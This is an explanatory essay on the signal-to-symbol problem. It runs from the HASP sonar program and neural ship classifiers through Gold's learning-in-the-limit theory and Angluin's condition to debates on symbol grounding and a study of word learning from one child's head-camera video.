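# The signal-to-symbol problem: whether learned systems can tie continuous sensory data to a finite set of shared symbols

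## What the signal-to-symbol problem asks

The signal-to-symbol problem is the question of how a system can tie sensor data, such as sound or images, to a finite set of symbols, such as the words "tug" and "tanker". It arises in artificial intelligence, robotics and philosophy because sensor readings vary endlessly, while reasoning and language use a limited set of symbols. HASP, an early program that did this with real data, identified ships from the sounds they make under water.

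*Signal-to-Symbol Transformation* (Nii, Feigenbaum and colleagues, 1982) describes the program HASP and its successor, SIAP. The work began in 1972, when ARPA, the research agency of the US Defense Department, asked scientists at Stanford University and the company Systems Control Technology to study ocean surveillance by hydrophone (underwater microphone). Conventional statistical processing of so much noisy sound looked too expensive. The hope was that a program with an analyst's knowledge of ships could do the job with far less computation.

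### One ship, from sound to name

A ship's propellers, shafts and engines give off sound at a few persistent frequencies and at harmonics, which are whole-number multiples of a base frequency. On a sonogram, a chart of sound energy by frequency and time, each persistent frequency appears as a vertical line. The program joined segments of these lines into whole lines, lines into harmonic sets, harmonic sets into noise sources such as propellers, and sources into a vessel with a class, position, speed and course.

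Nii and colleagues follow one ship, Vessel-1, through these levels. At 4:55 on the second day, a segment arrived that matched no recorded line. The program opened a new line for it, put that line into a new harmonic set, and attributed the set to a new source, Source-5. It then found that Source-5 and an older source had a ratio known from ships' machinery, which was evidence that both belonged to Vessel-1. The published example uses plant names for the ship classes. Source-5 could be the shaft of a Cherry-class ship (weight 6.0), the propeller of an Iris (5.0), the shaft of a Poppy (4.0) or the propeller of a Tulip (2.0). For the whole vessel, the weights were 8.4 for Cherry, 6.9 for Iris, 6.2 for Tulip and 4.8 for Poppy. The program also listed another regularity that a Cherry-class propeller should show but that had not yet appeared in the data.

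If-then rules carried evidence from level to level. One rule applies when a source belongs to ships of class Cherry or Iris and its harmonics have been stable for a while. Its conclusion is "Increase the confidence of Cherry and Iris by .3". Human experts estimated how much each rule should count. Nii and colleagues call the weights an informal measure of confidence, so scores of 8.4 and 6.9 rank two candidates but should not be read as probabilities. Evidence could also pass from higher levels to lower ones. After a report that a Rose-class ship was due in the area, detecting one likely Rose source prompted the program to look for the others.

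Between December 1976 and March 1978, the MITRE Corporation compared the program with two expert sonar analysts in three experiments. On a restricted scene derived from real ocean events, its results were comparable to an expert's. With data from several hydrophone arrays, its interpretation of the scene was as good as one analyst's and more thorough than the other's. In the third experiment, software also extracted the line segments, and the program's description of the scene was again very similar to the analysts', except that it reported significantly more contacts. A later experiment showed that the extra contacts came from the signal-processing software, which broke broad lines into erratic groups of narrow ones. Adding rules corrected most of the problem. The results are good, but the comparison involved only two analysts, and Nii and colleagues report MITRE's verdicts without error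 rates.

In HASP, people did the first step from signal to symbol by looking at the sonograms and marking the line segments. Nii and colleagues write that "HASP never saw real signals". SIAP, which ran from 1976 to early 1980, automated that step, but the sponsor insisted on existing signal-processing software, which smoothed away many of the clues on which HASP's performance had depended. To make up for the loss, the team had to add knowledge about ships and sources to the program's lowest level.

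People also supplied everything above the line segments, including the ship classes, the levels and the weights. The engineers got the rules from the main expert, a recently retired officer named John Miller, and his colleagues. HASP and SIAP therefore show that a machine can apply a mapping from signals to symbols once people have worked it out, whereas a learned system has to find the mapping itself from examples.

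### Signals, symbols and concepts

AI researchers were using the phrase "signal-to-symbol transformation" by 1982. In *Computational Vision*, a chapter of their 1987 textbook, Martin Fischler and Oscar Firschein called "signals-to-symbols" the dominant paradigm of computer vision. They meant a chain of steps from an array of brightness values, through edges and regions, to surfaces, objects and a description of the scene.

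A signal is what a sensor delivers, and it is still a signal, not a set of symbols, after it has been turned into numbers. Fischler and Firschein consider a typical digital image of their day, a grid of 256 by 256 points with 256 possible brightness levels at each. They conclude that digitising an image causes no fundamental loss of information, provided the samples are close enough together and the brightness levels are fine enough. Such a grid allows 256 to the power 65,536 different images, a number with more than 157,000 digits, which is too many for any learner to go through one by one.

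A symbol is a discrete token, drawn from a finite set, that stands for a concept. A concept is whatever sorts signals into those that belong to it and those that do not. In *On the Learnability of Physical Concepts*, Achille and Soatto (2022) identify a concept by the range of all signals it could ever produce, which they call its "efflux". The range of "tug" includes every recording that any hydrophone could make of any tug, in any weather and at any distance. A dataset is a finite sample from that range, and it can fit many concepts at once. In their example, a pile of photographs labelled "kitchen" could equally illustrate "indoors", "furniture" or "white stuff", and the label alone does not determine which.

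Nobody can store an endless range of signals, so a learner needs an encoding, a finite program that represents the range. The program may decide in finitely many steps whether any given signal belongs to the range, or it may list the range's members so that each eventually appears. Achille and Soatto often use "symbol" for the encoding itself, such as the numbers stored in a trained network. It helps to distinguish the two, because agents can share a token without having the same program behind it. A shared dictionary is a finite set of symbols that several agents use, each tying them to its own encodings. For example, two analysts may both write "tug" in the log, though one goes by the engine and the other by the propeller. Even if they agree on a hundred ships, they could still label the next one differently.

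### Learning the mapping

Most systems that now learn such mappings are neural networks. A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. It takes in a signal as a list of numbers and outputs one score for each symbol. The calculation runs through a series of layers, each feeding the next. Each layer multiplies its input by a table of weights, adds another list of weights, and passes every result through a non-linear function, often max(0, z), which replaces negative values with zero. Without the non-linear step, the layers would reduce to a single multiplication and addition, and the network could separate classes only by flat boundaries. A last operation, the softmax, turns the scores into positive numbers that add up to 1, such as 0.7 for "tug" and 0.1 for "tanker".

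Training needs a measure of how badly the outputs fit the examples, and this measure is the training loss. For classification the usual choice is the cross-entropy. With N labelled examples, where p(t) is the share that the network gives to the correct label of example t, it is

L(w) = −(1/N) · [log p(1) + log p(2) + … + log p(N)]

where w stands for all the weights together. An example on which the correct label gets 0.7 adds 0.36 to the sum in natural logarithms, and one on which it gets 0.1 adds 2.30. A perfect fit would bring the loss to zero.

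Gradient descent is the method for lowering it. The gradient, ∇L(w), records for each weight how fast the loss would rise if that weight went up slightly. The procedure moves every weight a little way in the opposite direction and then repeats:

w ← w − η · ∇L(w)

Here η is a small number that sets the length of the step. In practice, engineers use stochastic gradient descent, which estimates the gradient from a few examples at a time. This makes the path noisy but reduces the computation needed for each step. Achille and Soatto call this kind of training local learning because it changes the system in small steps, each chosen to improve the current score. The loss depends only on the examples in the dataset, so the rest of the concept's range doesn't directly influence the final weights.

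Soti, Sone and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Deployable Underwater Vessel Classification*, trained a network with about 11 million weights on DeepShip, a collection of 609 recordings from cargo ships, passenger ships, tankers and tugs. After 40 passes through the training data, the network classified 99.47% of that data correctly, but only 62.13% of the material from recordings kept out of training. The weights fit the training examples almost perfectly without capturing what ships of each type have in common.

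The same team's result on an older collection, ShipsEar, shows how easily a test can hide this. A much smaller network reached 99.10% on the test clips, but the available files do not record which recording each clip came from, so pieces of one recording may be in both the training and test sets. If so, the high score may mean only that the network matched each test clip to a neighbouring clip from the same passage of the same ship.

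More data and better starting points help somewhat. Cao, Zhang and Zhang (2026) recount in *ONCship* that the field has moved from descriptors designed by hand, like HASP's, to representations that networks learn. They assembled 4,521 hours of hydrophone recordings off British Columbia and took the ship types from the identification messages that vessels broadcast by radio. Their best network averaged 69.41% accuracy on the four DeepShip types when tested on ships absent from training. The extra recordings had raised its accuracy by 1.3 percentage points, less than the variation between repeated runs.

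In all of this work, people still supplied the names. The networks learned which sounds go with "tug", but the category already existed. Even methods meant to invent symbols usually leave part of the choice to their designers. *What Makes a Good Symbol for Hybrid Discrete-Continuous Planning?* (2026) surveys such methods in automated planning and finds that a grammar, a feature set, a code size or a pretrained vocabulary restricts the possible symbols before learning begins. The paper proposes deriving candidate symbols from the structure of the planning problem instead.

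### From robots to DeepFakes

The choice of symbols was already a central concern for the roboticists Bajcsy and Košecká (1995) in *The Problem of Signal and Symbol Integration*. They defined the signal-to-symbol transformation as finding an equivalence class, in which many different signal values receive one symbol and the system treats them as the same. The point of having symbols is to reduce the data, but this also discards information. They complained that early work on symbolic AI had never openly acknowledged the loss. The practical problem was to find the number of symbols that gives the most reduction for the least loss.

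Bajcsy and Košecká asked whether symbols are innate or learned, and how many an intelligent system needs. They answered that it depends on the task. A robot crossing a room has to pick out landmarks and obstacles, while one that grasps an object needs much finer detail about its size and where a hand can hold it. Discreteness could come from breaks in the world (such as the edge of an object), from the dynamics of the robot's interaction with its surroundings, or from the task. Symbols could also be commands. In their experiments with mobile robots, "GoTo" stood for a control procedure that drove the robot to a goal and around obstacles. But they wrote the basic control procedures themselves and assumed that designers would give the robot a model of its own mechanics in advance, so the problem is harder for a learner that starts with only examples.

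Achille and Soatto returned to the problem in 2022 because neural networks had become so good at producing signals. People could not tell DeepFakes, which are synthetic images and voices, from genuine ones, so the link between a recording and a real person seemed weak. Their practical case is authentication, in which a computer system must tie one physical person to one set of accounts and passwords, and an impostor may be able to generate whatever face or voice the system checks for. They argue that a learner can capture a concept, meaning that it settles permanently on a correct encoding after finitely many observations, although an outsider cannot in general know that this has happened.

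Whether they are right depends on three questions, and a yes to one does not bring a yes to the next.

- **Does a finite mapping exist?** Some finite program would have to sort every signal in an endless range correctly, including signals that no one has yet recorded. The type of network matters here as well, since some types may be unable to express the program at all.
- **Will training find it?** The right weights may exist and gradient descent may still never arrive at them. It may stop at weights that merely store the examples, as the DeepShip network seems to have done.
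- **Can others share it and check it?** HASP and SIAP printed their reasons in terms that sonar analysts used themselves, so an analyst who doubted "Cherry" could look up the ratio between shaft and propeller behind it. A trained network offers millions of weights and a record of past answers, and from these an outsider has to judge whether its "tug" covers the same ships as anyone else's.

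## The view that a concept can be captured but not known to be captured

Achille and Soatto claim that a learner can capture a concept, but that in general nobody can know that it has. Their claim rests on a theory of learning from examples in E. Mark Gold's 1967 paper *Language Identification in the Limit*. Gold treated a language as a set of strings of letters and asked whether a learner who sees the strings one by one can work out which language they come from. A set of strings has the same form as the range of a concept, so his theorems also apply to signals.

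### Deciding, listing and capturing

The learner faces a class of possible concepts, one of which is the true one, and receives observations one at a time. In labelled data, each signal is marked 1 if it belongs to the true concept's range and 0 if it does not. Positive-only data contain only signals that belong. In both cases, the theory assumes a complete stream, in which every signal that could appear eventually does.

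As before, an encoding is a program that either decides whether any given signal belongs to the range or lists the range's members. Anyone with a deciding program can use it to build a listing program, which goes through all possible signals in a fixed order and prints those that belong.

The reverse does not hold. Achille and Soatto's counterexample is the set of computer programs that halt when started without input. A procedure can list them by running the first program for one step, then the first two for two steps each, then the first three for three steps each, and so on, printing each program when it halts. This eventually prints every halting program. But a program that has not yet been printed may be slow or may run forever, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general procedure can tell which. Similarly, a listing program for "tug" might produce tug recordings endlessly and still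 be unable to reject a recording of a tanker.

Capture is a condition on the learner's whole sequence of guesses. Let F(t) be the program that the learner outputs after t observations. The learner captures the concept if there is some number T such that

F(t) = p for every t ≥ T,

where p is an encoding of the concept. T can depend on the concept and on the order of the data, and nothing in the definition requires the learner to know it. Achille and Soatto's word for this is "understanding", because a correct p covers the whole range, including signals that nobody has observed. A learner that sees the opening digits of π may settle on a program that computes all the others. A truly random sequence has no such program behind it, so there is nothing to capture. The definition is strict in one respect: a learner that alternated for ever between two correct programs would not satisfy it.

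### Guessing down a list

Gold's learner needs a class whose deciding programs a computer can list as p1, p2, p3 and so on. After each labelled observation, the learner outputs the first program on the list that correctly labels everything seen so far.

Suppose the concepts are "multiple of 1", "multiple of 2", "multiple of 3" and so on, in that order, and the true one is "multiple of 6". The first observation is 12, with label 1. Every whole number is a multiple of 1, so the learner guesses "multiple of 1". The next observation is 9, with label 0, which rules out 1 and 3, so the learner moves to 2. The third is 8, also with label 0, which rules out 2 and 4. The 12 has already ruled out 5, so the learner moves to 6 and stays there.

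The same thing happens with any listable class. Each wrong program listed before the right one mislabels at least one signal. Since the stream is complete, that signal eventually arrives with its true label, and the learner permanently rules out that program. The learner never rules out the right program, and only finitely many programs come before it. If the right program is number 50 on the list, the learner changes its guess at most 49 times.

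Gold also proved that no learner is uniformly faster than his, meaning at least as quick on every concept in the class and quicker on some. Suppose a rival guesses 6 as soon as it sees the labelled 12, while Gold's learner still guesses 1. If the concept is actually "multiple of 1", which also fits that observation, Gold's learner is already right for good and the rival is still wrong, so the rival is slower on that concept.

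This theorem is weaker than it sounds. It counts observations and ignores computing time. It also holds for every order of the list, so it gives no reason to prefer one order to another, and another learner could still beat Gold's on every concept anyone is likely to encounter.

Requiring a list also excludes the class of all sets of numbers that a program can decide. If someone had a complete list of deciding programs for such sets, they could write a new program that takes a number n, runs program n on it, and outputs the opposite answer. The new program would always halt, but it would decide a set that no program on the list decides. Achille and Soatto therefore consider only primitive recursive functions, which are roughly those that a program can compute with loops whose length it fixes before they start. They expect these to include most cases of practical interest, and they argue separately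 that physical objects form a listable class. *Learning Indexed Families of Recursive Languages from Positive Data* (Lange, Zeugmann and Zilles, 2007) surveys what learners can do with such listable classes.

### Labelled and positive-only data

Gold stated in his abstract, reproduced in the Language Evolution and Computation Bibliography, that the class of context-sensitive languages is learnable from labelled data, but that not even the class of regular languages is learnable from positive-only data. A regular language is one that a machine with a fixed amount of memory can recognise, such as the set of all strings with an even number of a's. The context-sensitive languages include all regular languages and many more, some of which need memory that grows with the length of the string.

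Achille and Soatto summarize this in one sentence, saying that Gold found context-sensitive languages learnable "from observations, but not regular languages". The two claims cannot both be true of the same kind of data, because a learner that succeeds on every context-sensitive language also succeeds on every regular one. The sentence makes sense only if the learner has labels in the first claim but not in the second.

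The positive-only result follows from a more general theorem of Gold's, which *Inductive Inference and Language Learning* states exactly. If a class contains every finite language and at least one infinite language, no learner can identify all its members from positive-only data. The proof uses an adversary who picks the infinite language and presents a single string from it, a, over and over. That is a complete stream for the finite language {a}, so a successful learner must at some point guess {a}. The adversary then adds a second string, b, and repeats the two until the learner guesses {a, b}, then adds a third, and so on. If the learner ever fails to reach the expected guess, it has failed on a finite language. Otherwise, it changes its guess infinitely often while the stream covers the whole infinite language, so it fails to identify the infinite language. Labels would defeat this adversary,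 since a complete labelled stream for {a} must include b labelled 0.

Positive-only data are common in practice. Achille and Soatto mention anomaly detection, where engineers have recordings of a machine running normally but few or none of it failing. The traditional example is children learning language. *A Characterization of List Language Identification in the Limit* (2025) describes them as constantly hearing valid sentences but seldom being given examples of invalid ones.

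Newer work finds the same gap between positive-only and labelled data. *On the Limits of Language Generation* (2024) proves that a learner given random labelled examples can identify the correct language in any countable collection, with a probability of error that falls exponentially as the number of examples grows. *(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2025) examines whether an algorithm can eventually tell if a language model produces statements outside the correct set. With positive-only data, this is as hard as identifying the set, but it is always possible when the detector also gets examples of incorrect statements.

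### The multiples of k

Achille and Soatto use the multiples of k to show how positive-only data can mislead. Suppose that k is 6 and the data are the positive examples 12, 30, 18 and 6. If "multiple of 1" is first on its list, Gold's learner guesses 1 and never changes its guess, because no positive example can contradict a concept that includes every number. Reordering the list would help with some values of k but not all, because only finitely many concepts can come before "multiple of 1", and the learner can never reach the infinitely many that follow it.

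A better learner guesses the greatest common divisor of the numbers so far, which is the largest number that divides them all. On these data it guesses 12 first and 6 from then on. This works for every k because the greatest common divisor of multiples of k is itself a multiple of k, and once k has appeared in the data, that divisor must be k. The class is therefore learnable from positive-only data, though not by going down a list.

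Achille and Soatto claim too much when they title their example "A concept that cannot be learned from one-sided examples". They cite Gold's theorem against the suggestion that a cleverer learner might succeed, and note in a footnote that the theorem assumes a class containing all finite concepts. The multiples of k don't meet that condition, because each of these concepts has infinitely many members.

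They are right, however, that a learner can succeed without knowing it has. After 12, 30, 18 and 6, observing a 9 would change the guess from 6 to 3. If k is 6, no 9 will appear, but the four numbers are also compatible with 3, 2 and 1. Since 6 has two prime factors and each change removes at least one, the learner can work out that at most two more changes are possible, but not whether any will happen.

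A learner that knows how the data arise can come close to certainty. Achille and Soatto leave open whether some learner would succeed with high probability on random positive examples, where no adversary chooses the order. In the case of multiples of k, suppose each observation is 6 times a whole number drawn evenly from a very large range. The greatest common divisor of the observations is 6 once these multipliers have no common factor above 1, which has a probability of about 61% after two observations, 96% after five and 99.9% after ten. The learner also gains evidence against smaller values of k. If k were 3, about half the observations would be odd, and ten even ones in a row would have a probability of about 1 in 1,000. Both calculations depend on knowing the sampling method, so they fail if an impostor chooses what the sensor receives.

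### Angluin's condition

In 1980 Dana Angluin gave a condition that separates classes learnable from positive-only data, such as the multiples of k, from those that are not, such as the regular languages. Each concept L in the class must have a tell-tale, a finite set T of its members such that no concept in the class both contains T and is strictly narrower than L. A learner that has seen T can guess L without the risk that the true concept is narrower. If the true concept is wider than L or otherwise different, some later observation will fall outside L and expose the error.

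The number 6 alone is a tell-tale for "multiple of 6". The concepts in the class that contain 6 are "multiple of 1, 2, 3 or 6", and none of these is narrower than "multiple of 6". The pair 12 and 30 is also a tell-tale, but the pair 12 and 24 is not, because both numbers also belong to the narrower concept "multiple of 12". In Gold's impossible case, the infinite language has no tell-tale, because every finite set of its strings is itself a narrower language in the class.

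The condition also suggests a way to repair Gold's learner, which is to have it output the first concept on the list that fits all the data and whose tell-tale has already appeared. The learner can then no longer get stuck on a concept that is too broad. If such a concept contained every observation and its tell-tale had appeared, the true concept would contain that tell-tale and be narrower, which the condition rules out. Given the pile of kitchen photographs, this learner would not output "indoors" until it saw, say, a bedroom.

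For learning to succeed, tell-tales must exist and the learner must have access to them. *Differentially Private Language Generation and Identification in the Limit* (2026) states both directions of Angluin's theorem. A learner that can look up the tell-tales can identify every language in the collection, and any algorithm that identifies them all can be used to compute the tell-tales. In some collections, every language has a tell-tale but no program can find them, so learning fails.

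The condition is demanding, but it does not exclude everything of interest. Angluin showed in 1979 that her pattern languages are learnable from positive-only data, as *Contrastive Identification and Generation in the Limit* (2026) notes. A pattern is a string with blanks, such as "x b x", where x marks a blank. Its language consists of every string made by filling the blanks, with the same filling wherever the same letter marks a blank. *A Characterization of List Language Identification in the Limit* calls Gold's results "drastically negative", and its claim that they rule out essentially any interesting collection with an infinite language is too sweeping.

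Researchers have also tried easier goals and richer data. *Contrastive Identification and Generation in the Limit* mentions work in which the learner may submit a short list of candidate languages and succeeds if the true one is among them. In other recent work, the learner sees the steps by which a machine accepts each string, and with these traces it can identify languages at every level of the standard hierarchy.

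The easiest of the new goals is generation, where the learner only has to produce new valid examples. Jon Kleinberg and Sendhil Mullainathan proved in 2024 that this is possible for very general collections of languages, including ones that no learner can identify. For example, if the language is the multiples of an unknown number k, a learner that has seen only 12 can produce 24, 36, 48 and so on without error, because k divides 12 and therefore all its multiples. The learner never has to find out what k is. So a system that produces flawless examples of a concept may not have captured it, and realistic output is weak evidence that an image generator has captured the concept it depicts.

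### What observation can settle

Philosophers have developed Gold's approach into a general account of inquiry called formal learning theory. In *Formal Learning Theory and the Philosophy of Science*, the philosopher Kevin Kelly asks which theories an inquirer can reliably tell apart, given how the evidence arrives.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Formal Learning Theory* (2002, revised 2026) distinguishes hypotheses by whether finite evidence can verify or refute them. A hypothesis is verifiable if, whenever it is true, the evidence eventually rules out every alternative. "Some raven is not black" is verifiable, since one white raven settles it. A hypothesis is refutable if, whenever it is false, the evidence eventually contradicts it, as a white raven contradicts "all ravens are black". A learner who guesses that all ravens are black until a counterexample appears will end up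 with the right answer either way. But if all ravens are black, the learner can never be sure of it. The entry quotes William James's phrase that "no bell tolls" when science finds the truth.

Inquiry can settle some questions in the limit even though their answers are neither verifiable nor refutable. The encyclopedia's example is a choice between "all but finitely many swans are white" and "all but finitely many swans are black". No finite number of sightings contradicts either, because the swans seen so far could be the exceptions. But an inquirer who switches sides whenever more than 70% of the swans so far have the other colour will eventually stop switching and stay with the correct answer. Kelly proved that this is possible in general exactly when each hypothesis is equivalent to a possibly infinite list of refutable hypotheses joined by "or".

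With positive-only data, "k is 6" is in the same class as the swan example. If k is really 12, every observation will be a multiple of 6, so nothing will contradict the hypothesis. If k is 6, no observation will rule out 3. The hypothesis "k is 6" satisfies Kelly's condition because it means that the greatest common divisor of the observations so far is 6 from the first observation onward, or from the second onward, and so on, and each of these claims is refutable. Only "k is 1" is verifiable, since a greatest common divisor of 1 cannot fall any lower.

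With labels, a learner can capture a concept and know that it has. In the earlier run, the learner saw 12 labelled 1, then 9 and 8 labelled 0. If it now sees 6 labelled 1, then k divides 6 but neither 9 nor 8, so k must be 6. Prior knowledge can have the same effect without any labels. If the learner knows that k is prime, the positive examples 12 and 9 establish that k is 3.

Whether a learner can know from finite data that it has captured a concept therefore depends on the class of possible concepts. It cannot know if, for any finite set of observations, the class contains another concept that fits them all and differs elsewhere. This is true of the primitive recursive class, because any deciding program in it can be changed to give a different answer for one unobserved signal and still belong to the class. Achille and Soatto are therefore right about the class they chose, but their claim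 needs the qualifier "in general". With a smaller class, the learner might be able to stop, but it would need a reason to believe that the class contains the true concept, and the data cannot provide that reason.

Another complaint about convergence in the limit, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy attributes to Wesley Salmon, is that it permits any behaviour at all in the short run. A learner may make absurd guesses for a million observations and still count as successful. One reply adds a second aim, that the learner should change its mind as few times as possible. The encyclopedia gives a theorem for problems in which the number of changes has a fixed upper limit. The learners that do best in the worst case are those that adopt a hypothesis only when it is the simplest one that fits the data. Roughly, a hypothesis is simpler if further evidence can overturn it in more successive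 steps. If the concept is the multiples of k, with an upper limit on k, the simplest hypothesis is the greatest common divisor of the numbers seen. After seeing 12, a learner that guesses 12 may later have to lower its guess to 6, then 3, then 1, whereas a learner that guesses 3 at once may have to raise it again. The theorem partly answers Salmon's complaint, since it limits how often the learner changes its mind but not how long it waits between changes.

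### The cost of enumeration

The practical objection to Gold's learner is that nobody could run it. There are 2 to the power n strings of n bits, so each extra bit of program length doubles the number of candidates. Soti and colleagues' ship classifier has about 11 million weights. Even if each weight could take only two values, the number of possible settings to search would have more than 3.3 million digits.

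Achille and Soatto fully concede the objection. They call the learner "a paragon that is utterly useless in practice", because the time and memory it needs grow rapidly and without limit. They keep it as a standard of what is possible in principle and turn to gradient descent for practical learning. In their view, gradient descent makes the guessing more efficient but may never reach the right guess, because a concept's structure can block it.

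This reply is fair if the question is whether any learner at all could get from signals to symbols. But the guarantee of capture holds only for a learner that nobody can run, not for the networks people actually use. Gold's theorem therefore doesn't support the claim that a particular trained network has captured "tug".

Achille and Soatto (2025), in *AI Agents as Universal Task Solvers*, returned to enumeration and studied how long it takes. They consider tasks that come with a verifier, a procedure that checks any proposed solution. Examples are proving a theorem with a proof checker or writing code that must pass given tests. Finding a factor of 91 is a simple case. A solver can try 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 and 7 in turn and stop at 7, because one multiplication confirms that 7 × 13 is 91. No such check confirms that k is 6 after four positive examples.

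With a verifier, brute force always succeeds if a solution exists, so the remaining question is how long it takes. Leonid Levin and Ray Solomonoff had shown that a universal solver can share its time among all possible programs, giving shorter programs larger shares. If A is a program that solves the task, the universal solver's time is at most

T(universal) ≤ 2^ℓ(A) · T(A),

up to constant factors, where ℓ(A) is the length of A in bits and T(A) is its running time. For a program of only 20 bits, the factor is already about a million. Learning helps by making useful programs shorter to describe, for instance by giving a name to a routine that many solutions share. If experience cuts the description from 20 bits to 10, the search becomes 1,024 times faster. Achille and Soatto prove that the logarithm of the best possible speed-up equals the amount of information that the training data contain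 about the solution.

The 2022 paper treats enumeration as an ideal that practical learners could not approach, while the 2025 paper uses it as the baseline for measuring what learning saves. The 2022 paper treats storing individual examples as a failure to capture the concept, but for a solver with a verifier, a stored fact may save time on a later task. Success also becomes weaker evidence that a system has learned, because with unlimited computing power a chess program could find the best move by searching every line of play, without having learned anything from past games. Achille and Soatto call such systems savants and recommend penalising the time they take.

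Achille and Soatto keep the 2022 claim about knowledge. They still describe an agent's picture of its surroundings as an abstract concept with a finite encoding, citing the earlier paper, and they set aside the case in which the agent must learn the verifier itself from data. For processes in which the next item depends on some finite but unknown number of earlier ones, they repeat that an observer can never know when it has seen enough. A ship classifier is in the same position. People can check its labels on ships they have already identified, but no program exists that could check every recording it might receive, and such a program would itself be a deciding program for "tug".

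## The view that symbols must be built up from sensing

Gold's theory doesn't address where a learner's labels come from. In practice, they come from people who already have the concept. On a rival view, the theory leaves out the main part of the problem, because symbols mean something to a system only if it has connected them to what it senses. Philosophers and AI researchers call this connection grounding. The psychologist Stevan Harnad gave the issue its classic form in *The Symbol Grounding Problem* (1990).

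### The dictionary and the zebra

Suppose someone tries to learn Chinese from a dictionary written entirely in Chinese. Each entry explains characters with other characters, so the learner never reaches anything they understand. Harnad thinks an adult might still manage it, since codebreakers have done something similar using a first language and their knowledge of the world. He thinks it is impossible for someone learning a first language, and compares this learner to a program that only manipulates symbols according to their shapes.

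The example builds on the philosopher John Searle's Chinese Room argument of 1980. Searle imagined himself following written rules to answer Chinese questions with convincing Chinese sentences, without understanding Chinese. Harnad concludes that the meaning of such symbols is "parasitic" on the meanings in people's heads. This is partly true of HASP's symbols, because people drew its line segments and wrote its rules.

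Harnad argues that connecting a program to the world is nearly the whole problem of cognition, in response to the usual claim that the program only needs the right connection, such as a camera. He proposes to build this connection from the bottom up, starting with iconic representations, which are analogue copies of what an object projects onto the senses, such as the many shapes that a horse casts on the retina. A system can judge how alike two inputs are by laying one icon over another. But it can't yet identify a horse, which means giving all horses the same name and withholding that name from mules and donkeys. There are too many icons for that, and they blend into one another.

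To identify things, a system needs categorical representations, which are icons reduced to the features that reliably distinguish members of a category from anything confusable with them. Harnad allows that some of the detectors for these features may be innate, but he expects a system to learn most of them. The name attached to a detector is an elementary symbol. Other symbols can combine elementary ones, as in "zebra" = "horse" & "stripes". A person who could identify horses and stripes could recognise a zebra at first sight from this description alone. In Harnad's terms, "zebra" inherits its grounding from the two simpler symbols. He thinks the names are only "an inert taxonomy" without such combinations.

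Harnad proposes using neural networks to learn the detectors. The network receives icons together with "feedback indicating their names" and adjusts its weights until it can tell the examples apart. He notes that the result is provisional, because the features only have to separate the alternatives the network has encountered. In Gold's terms, the detector is the learner's current guess, which the next animal may prove wrong. Combined symbols inherit mistakes as well as grounding. A horse in a striped blanket would count as a zebra, and if the horse and stripe detectors are each right 95% of the time and their errors are independent, both are right only about 90% of the time.

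To pass Harnad's test, a system must combine symbols by explicit rules and be able to discriminate, identify and describe everything its symbols refer to. If it passes, he considers the meanings intrinsic to the system, though he accepts that it might still lack subjective meaning. The second, behavioural requirement is very demanding, because a finite set of trials cannot in general show that a system succeeds across a concept's whole range.

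### Meaning supplied by the designer

Taddeo and Floridi, in *Solving the Symbol Grounding Problem* (2005), object that Harnad's networks get their meanings from people. Under their zero semantical commitment condition, the designer may not install any meanings in advance, and nobody who already understands the symbols may upload meanings later. The system may have its own computational, perceptual and even educational resources, as long as these are not themselves semantic. Taddeo and Floridi apply the condition to eight proposed solutions, including Harnad's, and reject them all.

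An imaginary robot called PERC illustrates the objection. It has a camera and a neural network, and is supposed to arrive at the category "quadruped animal". If people train the network with chosen examples and repeated feedback, the category comes from those people.

A labelled training set breaks the condition because the labels already sort the recordings into groups, which the system was supposed to do itself. The words used as labels are arbitrary, so a programmer could replace "tug" with "class 3" without changing anything the network learns. Soti and colleagues' ship classifier fails because people had already sorted its recordings by ship type, and Harnad's proposed network would fail in the same way.

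Taddeo and Floridi extend the objection to unsupervised networks, which find structure in unlabelled signals. They argue that designers still build in biases and feature detectors, and that someone has to check afterwards whether the groups make sense. The point about checking is weak, because a network that has put all the horse pictures in one group did so before anyone looked. The point about biases is stronger but hard to apply. For example, a designer might build in the assumption that neighbouring points in an image usually belong to the same object, and it is unclear whether this is a permitted perceptual resource or a forbidden semantic one.

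Müller (2015), in *Which symbol grounding problem should we try to solve?*, argues that nothing can meet the condition, including Taddeo and Floridi's own later solution. A learner with no biases would have no reason to group its signals one way rather than another. Children would also fail a strict version, because they inherit their sense organs and hear names from adults. The condition is more useful as a measure of how much of the sorting people did before the system started.

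Tamosiunaite, Kulvicius and Wörgötter (2021), in *Bootstrapping Concept Formation in Small Neural Networks*, reduced that share considerably. Their simulated agent received no labels, only feedback from an artificial world in which it performed virtual actions. At first it acted by reflex. Groups of artificial neurons then came to represent relations between the things it observed and began to guide its actions. However, the images first passed through several layers of a pretrained vision network, so the agent did not learn to see from scratch.

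### Words from one child's head camera

Vong, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Grounded language acquisition through the eyes and ears of a single child*, tried to learn words from data much closer to a child's experience. They used recordings from a camera that one child wore on their head between the ages of 6 and 25 months. From 61 hours of video, about 1% of the child's waking hours, they took 600,000 frames and paired them with 37,500 transcribed utterances.

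One part of their model turns a frame into a vector, which is a list of numbers, and another does the same for an utterance. Training makes the two vectors similar if the frame and the utterance occurred together, and dissimilar if they did not. In a batch of N pairs, let v(i) be the vector of frame i and u(i) the vector of its utterance. The loss for that frame is

−log [ exp(v(i)·u(i)/τ) / (exp(v(i)·u(1)/τ) + … + exp(v(i)·u(N)/τ)) ]

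where the dot measures similarity and τ is a constant that controls how sharply the model separates near matches. This is the cross-entropy from ship classification with a different source of labels. The correct answer is whatever someone said at that moment, and the wrong answers are the other utterances in the batch. The model makes the same comparison in the other direction, from utterances to frames. Nobody has to sort the pictures, although the method assumes that people often talk about what the child can see.

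In the test, the model had to choose which of four images matched a word, so guessing would be right 25% of the time. One set of images came from the child's own video and covered 22 concepts. The other had photographs of 64 kinds of object on a white background.

| Model | Child's own video | New photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on the child's video and speech | 61.6% | 34.7% |
| Same data, utterances paired with random frames | 26.7% | 25.6% |
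| Same data, vision network left untrained | 38.0% | 23.4% |
| CLIP, trained on 400 million captioned web images | 66.7% | 99.4% |
| Classifier trained on directly labelled images | 81.6% | 90.7% |

The score falls to chance when the pairing is random, so the model must have learned from words and objects occurring together. On the child's own video it comes close to CLIP, a widely used model trained on vastly more data. It does much worse on the new photographs, where only 16 of the 64 concepts scored above 50%. What it learned about the balls and spoons in one child's surroundings carried over only partly to balls and spoons in general.

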